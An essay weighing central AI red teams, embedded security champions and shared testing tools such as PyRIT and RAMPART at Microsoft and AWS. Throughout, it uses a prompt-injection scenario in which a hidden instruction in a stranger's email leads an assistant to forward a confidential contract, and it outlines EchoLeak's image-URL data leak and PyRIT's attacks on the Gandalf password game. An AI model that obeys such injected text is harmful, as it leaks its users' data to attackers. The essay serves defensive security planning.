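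Some programs run text from a language model as code. A data scientist may notice that an attacker can influence the text, and a security tester that running it is unsafe. Together they can see that the attacker could use prompt injection to run code on the company's machine. NVIDIA records such findings in a single framework, where the people responsible for the model, the software and the company's policies can all see the risks that affect them.

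The framework would also let separate teams share their findings, so it does not depend on a central group. NVIDIA offers little evidence on whether its own arrangement works better. Its *AI Red Team* page describes the systems the team has evaluated as "numerous and diverse", which doesn't show how much of the company's work the team can cover.

Microsoft has been less specific about whom its AI Red Team reports to. It says that the team is independent of product teams and belongs to a responsible-AI community that also includes researchers and engineers.

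### How much can a central group test?

The most obvious objection to a central group is that it will always be too small. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 100 red-team operations in 2025 and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. That works out to about one operation for every 25 reviews.

These figures don't show that the team tested 4% of Microsoft's AI products, because the two periods overlap by only six months and one figure counts reviews while the other counts operations. A review may cover a whole product or one new feature, and a product can be reviewed again when its developers switch to a newer model or add a language. The roughly 80 operations that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe covered more than 100 products, or about 1.25 each.

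At that rate, 100 operations would reach about 125 products. If every review concerned a different product, the team would have tested 5% of the reviewed products. If each product averaged five reviews, there would be only 500 products, and the team would have tested a quarter of them. The true share could be lower in either case, because the team may test a product more than once and runs some operations purely for research.

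The figures for 2024 are easier to compare because both cover the calendar year. There were 67 operations and more than 1,300 reviews, or about one operation for every 19 reviews. (The team's average of about twenty operations a year since 2021 therefore doesn't show how steeply the number has risen.) Since then, the team seems to have roughly kept pace with the growth in reviews, but it isn't catching up. Operations grew by about 50% in one year and reviews by about 90% in 18 months, or roughly 55% a year, a small difference given how rounded the figures are. The number of reviews per operation rose from 19 to 25 largely because the later count of reviews covers a period 18 months after the earlier one, while the counts of operations are only 12 months apart.

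Google's content testers completed over 350 exercises in 2025. They are a separate team that looks for problems such as content that endangers children, and one of their exercises may be much smaller than a Microsoft operation, so the count isn't evidence that Google tests more than Microsoft.

A central group can make each test useful to more products by testing the models they share. In 2024 Microsoft's team tested every Phi model and every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models. If the developers fix a weakness in one of these models, every product built on it may benefit. But testing the model alone would not reveal that the email assistant has permission to forward contracts.

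### What product teams test for themselves

Most products need some testing that the red team doesn't do. Under the rules in Microsoft's 2026 report, product teams do a basic risk assessment and check whether their safeguards reduce those risks. They get simplified guidance, record the results in a central tool and take further steps if the risk is higher. They also do some of their own red teaming, with tools and advice from the specialists.

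The AI Red Team concentrates on new technology and on products that could do serious harm. Other central staff run large automated tests that measure how often a system produces harmful output. Microsoft also hires outsiders. Over the past year it worked with ten firms with general experience of AI testing, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons. A central group can therefore do more testing without recruiting everyone it needs, although someone still has to decide what the outsiders test.

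Google divides the work in a similar way. Fabian and Crisp expect the engineers who build an AI product to do "adversarial testing", such as searching for prompts that produce bad answers. They reserve the term "red teaming" for attempts to reach an attacker's goal through the whole system. The email assistant's developers could send it a hidden instruction several hundred times whenever they changed the model. The red team would look for a way the developers hadn't thought of to get the contract out of the company.

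Microsoft uses a pre-release review to decide how much of this work each product needs. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the system uses their answers to assign a risk level and a list of requirements. The company also gives closer attention to what it calls Sensitive Uses, which are systems that could affect someone's legal status or chances in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. There were more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026, and over 30% involved agents or similar products.

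These categories do not cover every serious security problem. An assistant that sends a confidential contract to a stranger could cost a company a lot without injuring anyone or restricting their rights. Its developers would have to find the danger through the general questions or the SDL.

### Who recognises the risky products?

Supporters of a central group can reasonably respond to the capacity figures by saying that the group doesn't need to test everything. If only 50 of the 2,500 releases could do serious damage, 100 operations would be more than enough. A tool that suggests slide titles, for example, probably doesn't need specialist testing. But someone has to identify the right 50, and the specialists can't examine all 2,500 to find them, so they depend on what the product teams tell them.

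Asking developers factual questions about a product works much better than asking them to rate its danger, which requires knowledge they lack. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection can still say whether a product reads email from strangers. Factual questions also let the central group influence products it will never test, because its specialists can add a question whenever they discover a new kind of attack.

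The answers can still be wrong. Suppose developers must state on a form whether their assistant can send data outside the company. Before EchoLeak, a developer working on Microsoft 365 Copilot might honestly have answered no because Copilot could not send email, without knowing that data could escape when the user's program fetched an image. Others may answer carelessly, or choose the answer that avoids extra work before a deadline. Microsoft says it has added quality checks, which should catch some of these wrong answers.

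Products also change. An assistant that only summarises messages might deserve a low rating in March and a much higher one in June, when it can also send files, so the first set of answers would be out of date. The teams behind Microsoft 365 Copilot discuss their risks with responsible-AI experts before every release cycle, which is sensible for a product that reads people's mail but would be a lot of work for every small tool.

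A central group could check the sorting by attacking a random sample of low-risk products, but it would need to run a fair number of these operations to learn much. Suppose it tested 20 products and found no serious flaws. Even if its testers never missed a flaw, the true rate among low-risk products could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). At that rate, more than 300 of 2,400 such releases would have serious flaws. A single bad result would be more informative, because the specialists could check the developer's answers to see which question had failed to catch the problem.

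## The case for trained representatives in product teams

Supporters of part-time champions in product teams argue that the people who build a product know it best and are present when the team decides how it will work. They would train some of those people and let them contact the specialists directly. Another reason for the training is that a developer who knows why the specialists care about incoming email will describe an email assistant more usefully than one who is just filling in a form.

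Suppose the team behind the email assistant meets in April and someone proposes letting it send files. Reviewers outside the team may not hear about this until June, when the developers have written the feature and the sales staff have promised it to customers. A champion at the April meeting can ask whose text the model will be reading when it sends a file. The team might agree on a confirmation step within the hour, whereas in June the same change could delay the release. The champion needs to notice that a model reading strangers' text would be able to send files, and to know whom to call about it, but doesn't need to invent new attacks.

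A champion may also be more persuasive than someone from outside the team. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (2021), a paper on agile teams, which build software in short cycles, says that security practices often struggle because teams give them low priority or can't see how they would improve the project. Someone who works on the same code can explain the benefits in terms of the team's own product. The "security buddy" in Microsoft's original SDL came from the central security team, whereas a champion usually answers to the same manager as the colleagues whose work he or she questions.

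### How a champion programme works

A company first has to choose its champions. Volunteers are more likely to care about the work, but nobody may volunteer on the teams that most need a champion. Managers can nominate someone on every team, though a busy manager may pick whoever is easiest to spare.

Training works best when it prepares people for specific tasks, such as listing every source of text that reaches the email assistant's model. A general lecture on AI risk would not help much with that.

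The champion's manager then has to agree on what the champion will stop doing. A tenth of a working week is half a day, and without an explicit agreement the champion will probably lose that time to other work before the first deadline. Champions also need a named specialist who answers their questions. The specialists can use the same connection to warn every champion when an attack on one product might work on others.

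Companies also have to decide what a champion may approve. Some champions only give advice. Others could approve small changes themselves and send anything larger to a central reviewer, which saves the reviewer time but means some of the champion's mistakes will reach customers. Finally, they need to recognise champions' work, because a developer whose promotion depends on new features has little reason to spend half a day a week on anything else.

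### Microsoft's responsible-AI champions

Microsoft had champions for security, open-source software and competitors' products before it had them for AI. In the World Economic Forum's *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020), a Microsoft author described a champion as an expert whom colleagues in a particular place or work group could ask for advice or help in raising a problem. The company wanted champions for responsible AI because the ethics of technology was new to most employees and the advice had to reach engineers and sales staff all over the world. A data scientist might be the champion in a technical team, while the champion in a sales team would look at what prospective customers wanted to do with AI. The author called the programme "pivotal" to governance but gave no results.

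According to Microsoft's *Guiding hands*, part of the network began as groups that employees in several parts of the company had formed on their own to discuss how to use AI responsibly. The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019 to write and maintain its rules, then decided that every AI project needed an impact assessment. The volunteer groups became official teams of champions who guided and reviewed projects in their own parts of the company.

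The chain above the champions now reaches Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. The council's members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions. Leaders in each division help them put policy changes into practice, and champions in the product groups work with those leaders on daily questions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes one more level, a lead champion or pair of co-leads for each organisation within a division.

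A champion who disagreed with the email assistant's developers could therefore raise the matter with a lead champion, who could take it to the division leader and eventually to a vice president on the council. That route would be slow for ordinary technical questions. For those, Microsoft trains its champions to act as go-betweens for employees and the central governance teams, as its *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains.

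The clearest example of what champions do comes from Microsoft Digital, the company's internal IT organisation, which has more than 80 AI projects under way. During the design phase, a team registers its project in an online tool and names the champion who should review it. Before release, the team documents the data the system will use, the harm it could do and the safeguards. Central experts in responsible AI, security and privacy then carry out the final check on sensitive uses and projects that include generative AI.

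Microsoft says its teams have come to see these assessments as help from a trusted partner, and quotes several of its own managers in support. It doesn't report what share of projects changed because of a champion's advice, which would be better evidence.

Microsoft's training figures are large, but they count different groups of people:

- 99% of employees have completed the latest course on business conduct, in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics.
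- More than 3,000 engineers attended internal workshops on threat modelling for agents.
- More than 45 sessions on responsible AI since January 2026 attracted more than 4,000 attendees.
- Responsible-AI training and knowledge-sharing programmes reached more than 20,000 people over the past year, a figure that includes customers and policymakers.

The 4,000 may include people who came more than once. If everyone attended three sessions, only about 1,300 different people came. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) likewise refers to "thousands of engineers and product managers" with training in subjects such as prompt injection defences. None of these is a count of champions, and attendance doesn't show what anyone learned. Microsoft could test that fairly easily by showing people a design like the email assistant's before and after a workshop and counting how many notice the danger.

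Champions are also only part of Microsoft's responsible-AI staff. In 2023 Microsoft counted nearly 350 people who worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. The company describes a champion's work as a duty added to a full-time role. When a deadline is near, time for an added duty is harder to protect than time for a core part of the job.

### Security Guardians at Amazon Web Services

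At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, a central application security engineer must independently review every new service or feature before launch. Product teams grew faster than the security team, so the engineers could not keep up with the reviews. To shorten the reviews without dropping the requirement, AWS started a programme that trains volunteers in the product teams, called Security Guardians, to prepare work for review.

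A Guardian gets the team to start a threat model while it is still designing the product, then makes sure the developers build the defences it requires. The Guardian also helps with security scans and other tests. When the team is ready for its review, the Guardian first checks that the design documents, threat model and scan results are complete and that the product is ready for penetration testing, in which testers attack it with permission. A central engineer then does the final review and, according to AWS, can decide "go or no-go" on every release.

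This arrangement addresses a concern that champions may be too close to the product to judge it. Someone independent checks the Guardian's work and can catch honest mistakes. A Guardian who wants a delay also doesn't have to persuade the team's manager alone.

AWS reports that reviews produced 22.5% fewer findings of medium or high severity and took about 26.9% less time. AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership* describes the time reduction as applying when a Guardian was involved, which suggests a comparison between reviews with and without one. AWS doesn't give the number of reviews, the period or how it chose the products to compare.

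The teams with Guardians may have been better at security from the start. AWS says its central engineers began with developers they knew from earlier reviews to be interested in security. It also suggests that other companies include among their first adopters teams that already give security a high priority. Suppose that, before the programme existed, 100 reviews of such teams' products produced 31 serious findings and 100 reviews of other products produced 40. If all the Guardians then came from the first group, AWS would see 22.5% fewer serious findings in reviews with Guardians even if the Guardians did nothing.

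AWS's description of its own first Guardians suggests that the comparison is more likely to overstate the program's benefit than to understate it. It could still understate the benefit, because AWS also recommends recruiting teams with high-risk products, and their reviews might produce more findings than average.

The two results also may not be independent. AWS takes fewer findings at the final review as a sign that teams are fixing problems earlier, which is the programme's purpose. But a central engineer who trusts the Guardian might spend less time looking and so find less. To separate these explanations, AWS could count the flaws that outsiders find after release. It could also randomly assign Guardians to half of the teams that want one and compare the two groups.

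I expect some of the improvement is real, since incomplete paperwork wastes a reviewer's time and a Guardian can easily catch it. But the figures are weak evidence of how much a company would gain by appointing champions in teams that hadn't asked for them. They also cover security reviews in general, and AWS doesn't say how well Guardians deal with flaws specific to AI.

### Who makes a good champion?

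Both companies look for enthusiasm. Microsoft chose early adopters as champions, and AWS wants people with high standards who will defend security in arguments with their team. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, give a reason not to choose only people who believe in the rules.

They reanalysed a survey from one large company with thousands of staff. The survey designers had first interviewed employees about times when security got in the way of their work, and turned the answers into short scenarios. In one, an employee has to send data to a client but the company's systems provide no secure way to do it. Each person answered three or four such questions, and the available answers corresponded either to a level of commitment to security policy or to one of four ways of dealing with a problem:

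- Individualists find their own solution.
- Egalitarians look for one with their colleagues.
- Hierarchists rely on the existing systems.
- Fatalists feel that their own actions make little difference.

There were 608 complete responses, and 267 people added comments. Among those with the highest commitment to security, 45% were Hierarchists, the type closest to the usual idea of a security champion. Yet Hierarchists were the least likely to comment. About 25% did, compared with 43% of Individualists. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a company that picks its most obedient employees as champions will hear less about rules that don't work.

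One employee in the operations division commented that teams shared logins to certain systems because individual logins might not be working. A champion who saw the job as promoting policy would tell these colleagues to stop. Becker and colleagues want champions who would also tell the security department to repair the logins, since only the department can do so.

The divisions differed considerably. Among the people most committed to security, 55% of those in operations were Fatalists, compared with 20% in sales and services. Becker and colleagues conclude that one kind of champion won't suit every division. In operations, for example, people seem to understand security quite well but expect someone else to handle it, so another awareness course would probably achieve little.

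The employees in this research chose between answers to imaginary situations, and they might act differently at work. The researchers could not control who responded within each division. The survey covered general staff at a single company, which had not compared teams that had champions with teams that didn't. The study therefore can't show whether champions reduce the number of flaws. It is more useful as a warning about what a company might lose if it chooses them badly.

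The same problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose the central group requires the email assistant to ask for confirmation before it sends any file. An employee who sends forty files a day will soon click "yes" without reading, and the rule will provide no real protection. A champion who talks to users could report this and suggest asking only when the recipient is outside the company. Otherwise, the specialists who wrote the rule might not find out until an attack succeeded.

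### What champions cost

Champions take up engineering time, which is easy to overlook because the company doesn't hire anyone for the role. If a company with 10,000 engineers has one champion for every ten of them, and each champion spends a tenth of the week on the role, its 1,000 champions together use as much time as 100 full-time employees. This time doesn't appear in the security budget because each product team supplies a small share of it, which slows the team's work on its own product.

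AWS's experience suggests a lower figure. AWS says that a Guardian spends an average of 3.5 hours a month on activities such as answering questions and helping to plan security tasks. With a working month of 160 hours, 1,000 Guardians would use the time of about 22 full-time posts. AWS also says that each application security review takes about four hours of effort. If the Guardian does that work and the 3.5 hours don't already include it, one review a month per Guardian would raise the total to about 47 posts. Each Guardian would have to do about three reviews a month to reach a tenth of their working time.

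The company recovers some of this time. If a Guardian spends four hours preparing for a review and the central engineer then needs 26.9% less time, the company saves hours overall only if the review would otherwise have taken the engineer more than about 15 hours. This assumes that AWS measured hours of work, but it may have measured days from start to finish. Even a net loss of hours could be worthwhile, because an application security engineer's time is harder to replace than a Guardian's. AWS says security professionals take much longer to hire than other technical staff.

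For AI products, the time champions need depends heavily on what a company expects them to do. Asking whose text the model reads takes a few minutes in a meeting. Running a prompt injection several hundred times, checking the results and repeating the test after every change could fill the half-day each week, unless a tool does most of it. Training also takes time, and new kinds of attack will make some of it out of date.

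### Objections to relying on champions

Critics point out that most champions can't stop a release. Microsoft says in its training material that its responsible-AI champions concentrate on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A champion who discovers that an email assistant follows instructions from strangers can tell the manager, but the manager can still release it the next day.

This restraint is sensible because developers will show an unfinished design to a colleague who wants to help, but may hide it from someone who could block it. The approach is much safer, though, if someone else has the power to refuse. At AWS the central reviewer has that power, and Microsoft has its release assessments. A company with champions but no such reviewer would depend entirely on persuasion, and the champion would often have to persuade their own manager. Such a champion needs a way to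 raise concerns outside the team. Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI, which could help in a serious case, but whistleblowing is a drastic step for an ordinary disagreement about a deadline.

Another objection is that champions change teams, get promoted or lose interest, and take much of what they learned with them. AWS warns that finding and preparing Guardians brings little return if they then stop taking part. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 champions give up the role each year and a replacement takes three months to find and train. At any time, about 50 teams will have no working champion, and these may not be the teams that need one least.

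A second champion in each important team would cover most absences, at twice the cost. Written threat models and test results also help, because they show a new champion what the last one worried about. Neither helps much if every champion finds the role thankless and leaves it within a year, so companies also have to make the role more rewarding.

AWS gives Guardians coloured belts, as in martial arts, for their achievements. It also sends senior leaders a quarterly newsletter that names the Guardians in their organisations and lists the reviews they completed, and it gives managers figures on each Guardian's contribution. The figures probably help a Guardian who wants a promotion more than the belts do, but only if managers count that contribution alongside new features.

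Rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. AWS's customer guide *Build a Security Champions Program* proposes competitions for the team that fixes the most flaws and for the team in whose code the security staff find the fewest. A team can improve its chances in the first by writing worse code and then fixing it, and in the second by showing the security staff less of its code. A prize for telling the security staff about a new kind of attack would be safer, because other teams would benefit from the report.

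AWS also mentions placing security engineers directly in product teams, which avoids several of these problems. These engineers would have the time, the training and a career in security. The 100 posts from the earlier calculation would provide one full-time engineer for every ten teams of ten. That engineer would probably know far more about attacks than a champion, but would miss most of the meetings where the teams decide what to build.

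## The case for building tests and controls into shared tools

A champion who learned about hidden instructions in March may not think of them in October, when a colleague connects the email assistant to the company's calendar. By then the champion may also have moved to another team. People who favour shared tools want specialists to put what they know into software, so that applying it doesn't depend on a champion being there and remembering it. Some of that knowledge would become tests that run whenever a developer changes the code. The rest would become controls that are already switched on in the platform where product teams build.

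A test can show developers that an AI assistant forwarded a contract to a stranger, but they still have to fix the problem. A control prevents the contract from being sent, even if nobody on the team has heard of prompt injection.

### From a red-team finding to an automatic test

Microsoft's AI Red Team first automated its own work. PyRIT, its free attack tool, started as a set of one-off scripts. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six parts that a tester can combine: a collection of prompts, converters that rewrite them (by translating them, for example), a connection to the system under attack, a scorer that judges each response, a memory that records every exchange, and an "orchestrator" that runs the whole attack. In a simple attack, PyRIT sends a list of prompts and collects the responses. In a more complex one, a second language model reads each reply and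 writes the next message.

Before the release of Phi-3, the red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models. PyRIT sent more than a thousand prompts and scored the responses in 15 categories of harm, but people still conducted some of the conversations that needed more skill by hand. Lopez Munoz and colleagues also say that the team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. This may be a count of products, since Bullwinkel and colleagues later counted about 80 operations.

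PyRIT suits a specialist looking for new weaknesses in a finished product. A product team also needs to make sure known weaknesses don't come back. Microsoft built RAMPART on top of PyRIT for that purpose and released it in May 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* says one reason for building it was that an attack on one product often works on another with small changes, but the lesson tends to stay in the first product's report.

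Suppose the red team has found that a hidden instruction in a stranger's message can make the email assistant forward a contract. An engineer on the assistant's team can turn this finding into a RAMPART test, which is an ordinary file for pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. Microsoft's *Overview* sets out what the engineer has to supply. For the email assistant, that would be:

- an adapter, the code through which RAMPART sends requests to the assistant and sees its replies and tool calls
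- a way to put the malicious message in a test mailbox
- a harmless request, such as a summary of the morning's messages
- the condition that counts as a failure, here any attempt to send a file to an outside address

According to Microsoft's *XPIA* (short for cross-prompt injection attack), RAMPART then plants the message, waits until the assistant can find it, sends the harmless request and checks what the assistant does. It stops as soon as it detects the failure, or after five exchanges unless the engineer sets another limit. It then removes the message, even if the test crashes.

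The engineer adds the test to the product's CI, so it runs each time someone changes the assistant. If the new calendar connection lets the old attack work again, the build fails and the developers can see why before customers get the change. Microsoft wants engineers to treat such a failure like any other bug. It also suggests that whoever gives an agent a new tool add the matching test in the same code change.

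A team could pass the attack test by making the assistant ignore all mail from outside the company. RAMPART therefore also needs tests for behaviour that the agent should show, such as summarising a stranger's harmless message. It includes such tests, which Microsoft calls probes.

Tests can also start from a written rule rather than a red-team finding. ASSERT, another free tool that Microsoft introduced in 2026, turns a rule about an agent's behaviour into repeatable tests. Microsoft has also put PyRIT into Foundry, its service for building AI products, where customers can choose from more than 20 attack strategies.

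### How the tool decides whether an attack worked

RAMPART's built-in checks are simple rules. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* describes rules that detect whether the agent called a particular tool, whether its reply contained certain text, and whether something happened outside the conversation, such as a request to a web address. Engineers can combine these rules, which don't need another language model to judge the result. The tool rule checks what the agent did, which may differ from what its reply described.

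The rules work only if RAMPART has access to the evidence. If the adapter reports only the assistant's text, the tool rule will never detect anything, even when the assistant has sent the contract. In a prompt-injection test with such an adapter, RAMPART changes a "safe" verdict to "undetermined".

This precaution doesn't help if the engineer monitors the wrong route for data leaving the system. A test that checked only for sent email would have missed EchoLeak, in which the data left through an image's URL. A rule about web requests could have caught the attack, but only if the engineer had thought to check web requests and the adapter had reported this one.

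The same tests can help after an incident. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar described how Microsoft's AI incident responders took one reported vulnerability, generated 100 variants with RAMPART and tested their repairs against all of them. He said this took hours and would have taken experts weeks by hand. CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents* puts the manual work at one week. The saving is large either way, but neither article gives the number of incidents it is based on, and the manual time appears to be an estimate.

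### How many times to run each test

An agent may refuse an attack twice and comply the third time, as Siva Kumar told IT Brew. RAMPART can therefore repeat a test, with a fresh session for each trial. The engineer chooses how many trials to run and what share of them must be safe.

If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a team that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed. For a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, the team needs 59 trials, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, the team needs 299 trials.

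Stricter testing also blocks more acceptable builds. Suppose the company tolerates a 5% failure rate, so it runs 20 trials on each build and blocks the build if two or more fail. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 5% will still be blocked about 26% of the time, even when the developer has changed only the colour of a button.

That developer will probably run the tests again, and the second run will usually pass. But rerunning also helps bad builds pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 10%, twice the limit, passes a single run 39% of the time but has a 77% chance of passing at least one of three runs. A team that allows repeat runs should add up the trials from all of them instead of counting only the latest.

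Each trial is also a full conversation with an agent, which costs money. Microsoft's *CI Integration* warns that these tests may take longer than ordinary ones. If a trial takes 30 seconds, 59 in a row take about half an hour. A team with 40 such tests would need 2,360 trials for every code change, which would take nearly 20 hours in sequence. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the bill. The team could save money by running a few trials on every change and the full number overnight, but it would find some problems a day late.

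These calculations are valid only if the trials are independent. Starting a fresh session each time helps, but all the trials in a batch may use the same malicious message. Suppose one wording in 20 always works and the other 19 never do. The average success rate is still 5%, yet a team that picks one wording at random and tries it 59 times has a 95% chance of seeing no successful attacks. Trying 59 different wordings once each would be much more likely to reveal the problem. This is a good reason to generate variants, as Microsoft's incident responders did, before spending money on more repetitions.

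Microsoft's own examples use far fewer trials. The first test in Microsoft's *Quickstart* runs three trials and requires 80% of them to be safe, which in practice means all three. The test would miss an attack that succeeds 5% of the time in 86% of cases. Three trials are enough to show a beginner how the tool works, but a team that uses the same settings to test a real product will miss most rare failures.

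Another example uses ten trials, again with an 80% threshold, but the documentation contradicts itself. *CI Integration* and Microsoft's *pytest Integration* both state that a test passes if at least 80% of its trials are safe, and also that any unsafe trial makes it fail. If the second rule is correct, the 20% allowance would cover only trials that ended in an error or without a clear verdict.

If the attack succeeds 5% of the time, a rule that allows two unsafe trials in ten will block about 1% of builds, and a rule that allows none will block 40%. If the attack succeeds 20% of the time, the lenient rule will block 32% and the strict one 89%. A team should check which rule its version applies. The lenient rule might be adequate when the failure is a clumsy summary, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an assistant may handle contracts.

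### Questions before anyone writes code

RAMPART can only test a working agent. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always come from a design mistake that nobody questioned early enough, such as a decision to give an agent access to a tool. It released Clarity alongside RAMPART to get teams to discuss such decisions before they write code.

Clarity holds a structured conversation with the team about the problem, the possible solutions and what could go wrong. In Microsoft's example, a team wants to let several people edit a document at once. The questions include what should happen when two people edit the same paragraph, and whether they need to see one another's cursors or only need to know that nobody will lose any work. Different answers lead to quite different designs. For the email assistant, a similar question is whether it needs to send files at all, or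 could prepare a draft for the employee to send.

Several AI "thinkers" then examine the plan separately, looking for security problems, human error, hostile users and operational trouble. The team sorts through the results, and Clarity saves the conclusions and the reasons for each decision as text files beside the code. Colleagues can review these files like any other change. When one file changes, Clarity reminds the team to recheck any files that depend on it. For example, if the team records in June that the assistant can now send files, Clarity should remind it to revisit the risks it listed in March.

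Clarity could do part of a champion's job, including raising the awkward question at the April meeting. But someone has to start the conversation, and the team can ignore the results. Several models can also produce a long list of possible failures, and developers with little security knowledge may struggle to tell which ones matter. Microsoft's announcement doesn't say how many teams changed a design after using Clarity.

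### Controls that every product inherits

Microsoft and Amazon both offer ready-made controls for agents, and these controls act at different points in an attack. When the stranger's message reaches the email assistant, an input filter can examine it before the model acts on it. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, looks for text that tries to override the system's instructions. Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which helps the model distinguish untrusted text from trusted text.

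Filters and spotlighting make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that an attack will fail. Filters also stop some legitimate messages. If a company's assistants read a million harmless emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, employees will miss a thousand emails a day. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce that number but let more attacks through.

The next control is the agent's identity. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent an identity that other systems can verify. Administrators can then see which agent took an action and block that agent if something goes wrong. This is much harder when an agent uses an employee's account, since blocking the account also locks out the employee.

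Tool permissions determine what the agent may do under that identity. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets a company write rules for which agents may use which tools and data, and under what conditions. Amazon's AgentCore Policy does a similar job. The essay *be right* (2026) describes AgentCore Policy's limits on tool calls as precise and deterministic, meaning the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Amazon also has software that turns rules written in ordinary language into exact ones.

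Such a rule holds however the attack is worded, but it can be incomplete. A rule that covers email but not images would not have stopped EchoLeak. A rule translated from ordinary language can also be exact but differ from what its author meant, so someone should test it.

When an action is too useful to forbid but too risky to allow freely, the platform can require a person's approval. Copilot Cowork, a feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, requires explicit approval before it takes a sensitive action. Browse with Copilot lets users watch the agent work and take over. Approval works best when permissions already block most dangerous actions, because requests are then rare enough for people to read.

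The main advantage of a shared control is that it reaches teams no specialist has met. Suppose 300 teams build agents on the same service and the central group has spoken to 30 of them. A filter that is on by default protects all 300, except any that turn it off, whereas a written guideline protects only the teams that follow it. When the specialists improve the filter, every product can benefit without any change to its own code.

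A mistake in the shared filter also affects all 300 products, and an attacker who gets past it once can try the same message on the others. Products built outside the platform get no protection. Permissions are harder to set centrally, because the platform's designers can't know whether a particular assistant has a good reason to send files. Many busy teams will leave sending on if the platform allows it by default, but if it's forbidden, someone will have to judge requests for exceptions.

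Shared controls can also make the tests more reliable. Microsoft's platform records agents' actions and each time a rule takes effect, and a RAMPART adapter could use these records to report tool calls it would otherwise miss.

### What automatic checks miss

A test based on a past finding checks only for the kind of attack already found. Microsoft warns that red teaming is different from benchmarking, because existing benchmarks often fail to capture new kinds of harm. RAMPART's documentation lists only one type of attack so far, prompt injection through the agent's data. That is a sensible starting point, since both EchoLeak and the attack on the email assistant were of that type, but passing the tests doesn't show a team whether its system can resist other types of attack.

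Developers can also fit the product to the test. If they see the same 40 malicious messages every day, they may adjust the assistant until it rejects those 40 but remains vulnerable to others. The central group could detect this by keeping some messages secret or generating new ones before each release. Even a fixed test saves red teamers from checking by hand whether old flaws have returned, so they can spend that time looking for new ones.

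Automated judges make mistakes as well. RAMPART's built-in rules can't decide whether a summary is misleading, so a test of that sort usually needs a person or a language model as the judge. Lopez Munoz and colleagues include an instructive example. They set PyRIT against Gandalf, a practice game in which a chatbot guards a password, and it beat the first four of ten levels. In one conversation, however, the chatbot gave a password with one letter wrong and the AI judge recorded a success. The judge had noticed that the reply contained a password but hadn't compared it with the real one. (The wrong letter could be a misprint in the paper, but the judge's stated reason doesn't mention any comparison.)

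Microsoft's researchers have found significant problems with the validity of AI judges and of common red-teaming measures, and they say both can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge flags all 10 but also flags 3% of the harmless ones. About 30 of its roughly 40 alarms will be false. Someone has to read all 40, and should also read a sample of the responses the judge passed, since real judges miss some harmful responses too.

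A team may also treat a pass as proof of safety. If none of 59 trials succeeds, the team can be fairly confident that this attack, in these wordings, works less than about 5% of the time. A manager who sees only a green tick in a release review may conclude more than that. *AI Evals*, a guide to testing AI products, lists a common complaint from developers that tests pass but users still run into problems. The guide covers AI testing in general, but a security team has even more reason to worry, because attackers deliberately look for what the tests left out.

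*be right* calls for benchmarks that record both whether a failure happened and how severe it was. If an assistant handles 19 emails properly and leaks a contract on the twentieth, its pass rate is 95%, the same as if its one failure had been a clumsy summary. A reviewer would learn more from a short statement of which attacks the team tried, how often each succeeded and what the attacker gained.

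Little public evidence exists yet on whether these tools reduce flaws in finished products. Siva Kumar says Microsoft's engineers used both RAMPART and Clarity before the release. But neither the announcement nor the coverage in Help Net Security, CyberScoop and IT Brew gives the number of teams that used them or cites an independent evaluation. PyPI, the public library of Python software, lists version 0.1.0 of RAMPART, a number that usually indicates an early project.

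PyRIT has a longer record. By July 2024 it had about 1,500 stars on GitHub, where people use stars to bookmark or recommend software, and by 2026 more than a hundred people outside Microsoft had contributed to it. These figures show interest, but someone can star or improve a tool without running it on a product.

A team can write a RAMPART adapter for any agent that accepts requests from a program. But RAMPART comes with a ready-made way to plant test files in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, and a team that keeps its files elsewhere may have to write its own. Hatem Ayad, a former Microsoft employee who is now chief technology officer at Clarvos, told IT Brew that companies have to be close to Microsoft's ecosystem to use RAMPART, which probably overstates the limitation.

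Companies that use these tests could produce better evidence with little extra work, because CI already records every run. They could report how many changes the tests blocked, how many of those a person later confirmed as dangerous, and how many flaws the red team found in products that had passed.

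## Do security skills carry over to AI systems?

Shared tools reduce AI security work, but someone still has to write the tests and investigate the failures. If security staff can learn to do this in a few weeks, a company can give most of the work to its existing teams and have the specialists mainly teach. Otherwise, the specialists have to keep doing the hardest tests themselves.

The best evidence for handing the work to existing security teams would be that their engineers, after some training, found nearly as many AI flaws as specialists did, and could still do so six months later when the attacks had changed. A strong central group would make more sense if these engineers kept missing flaws specific to models, or if their knowledge went out of date faster than the company could retrain them. Surveys of how confident engineers feel would be weak evidence either way.

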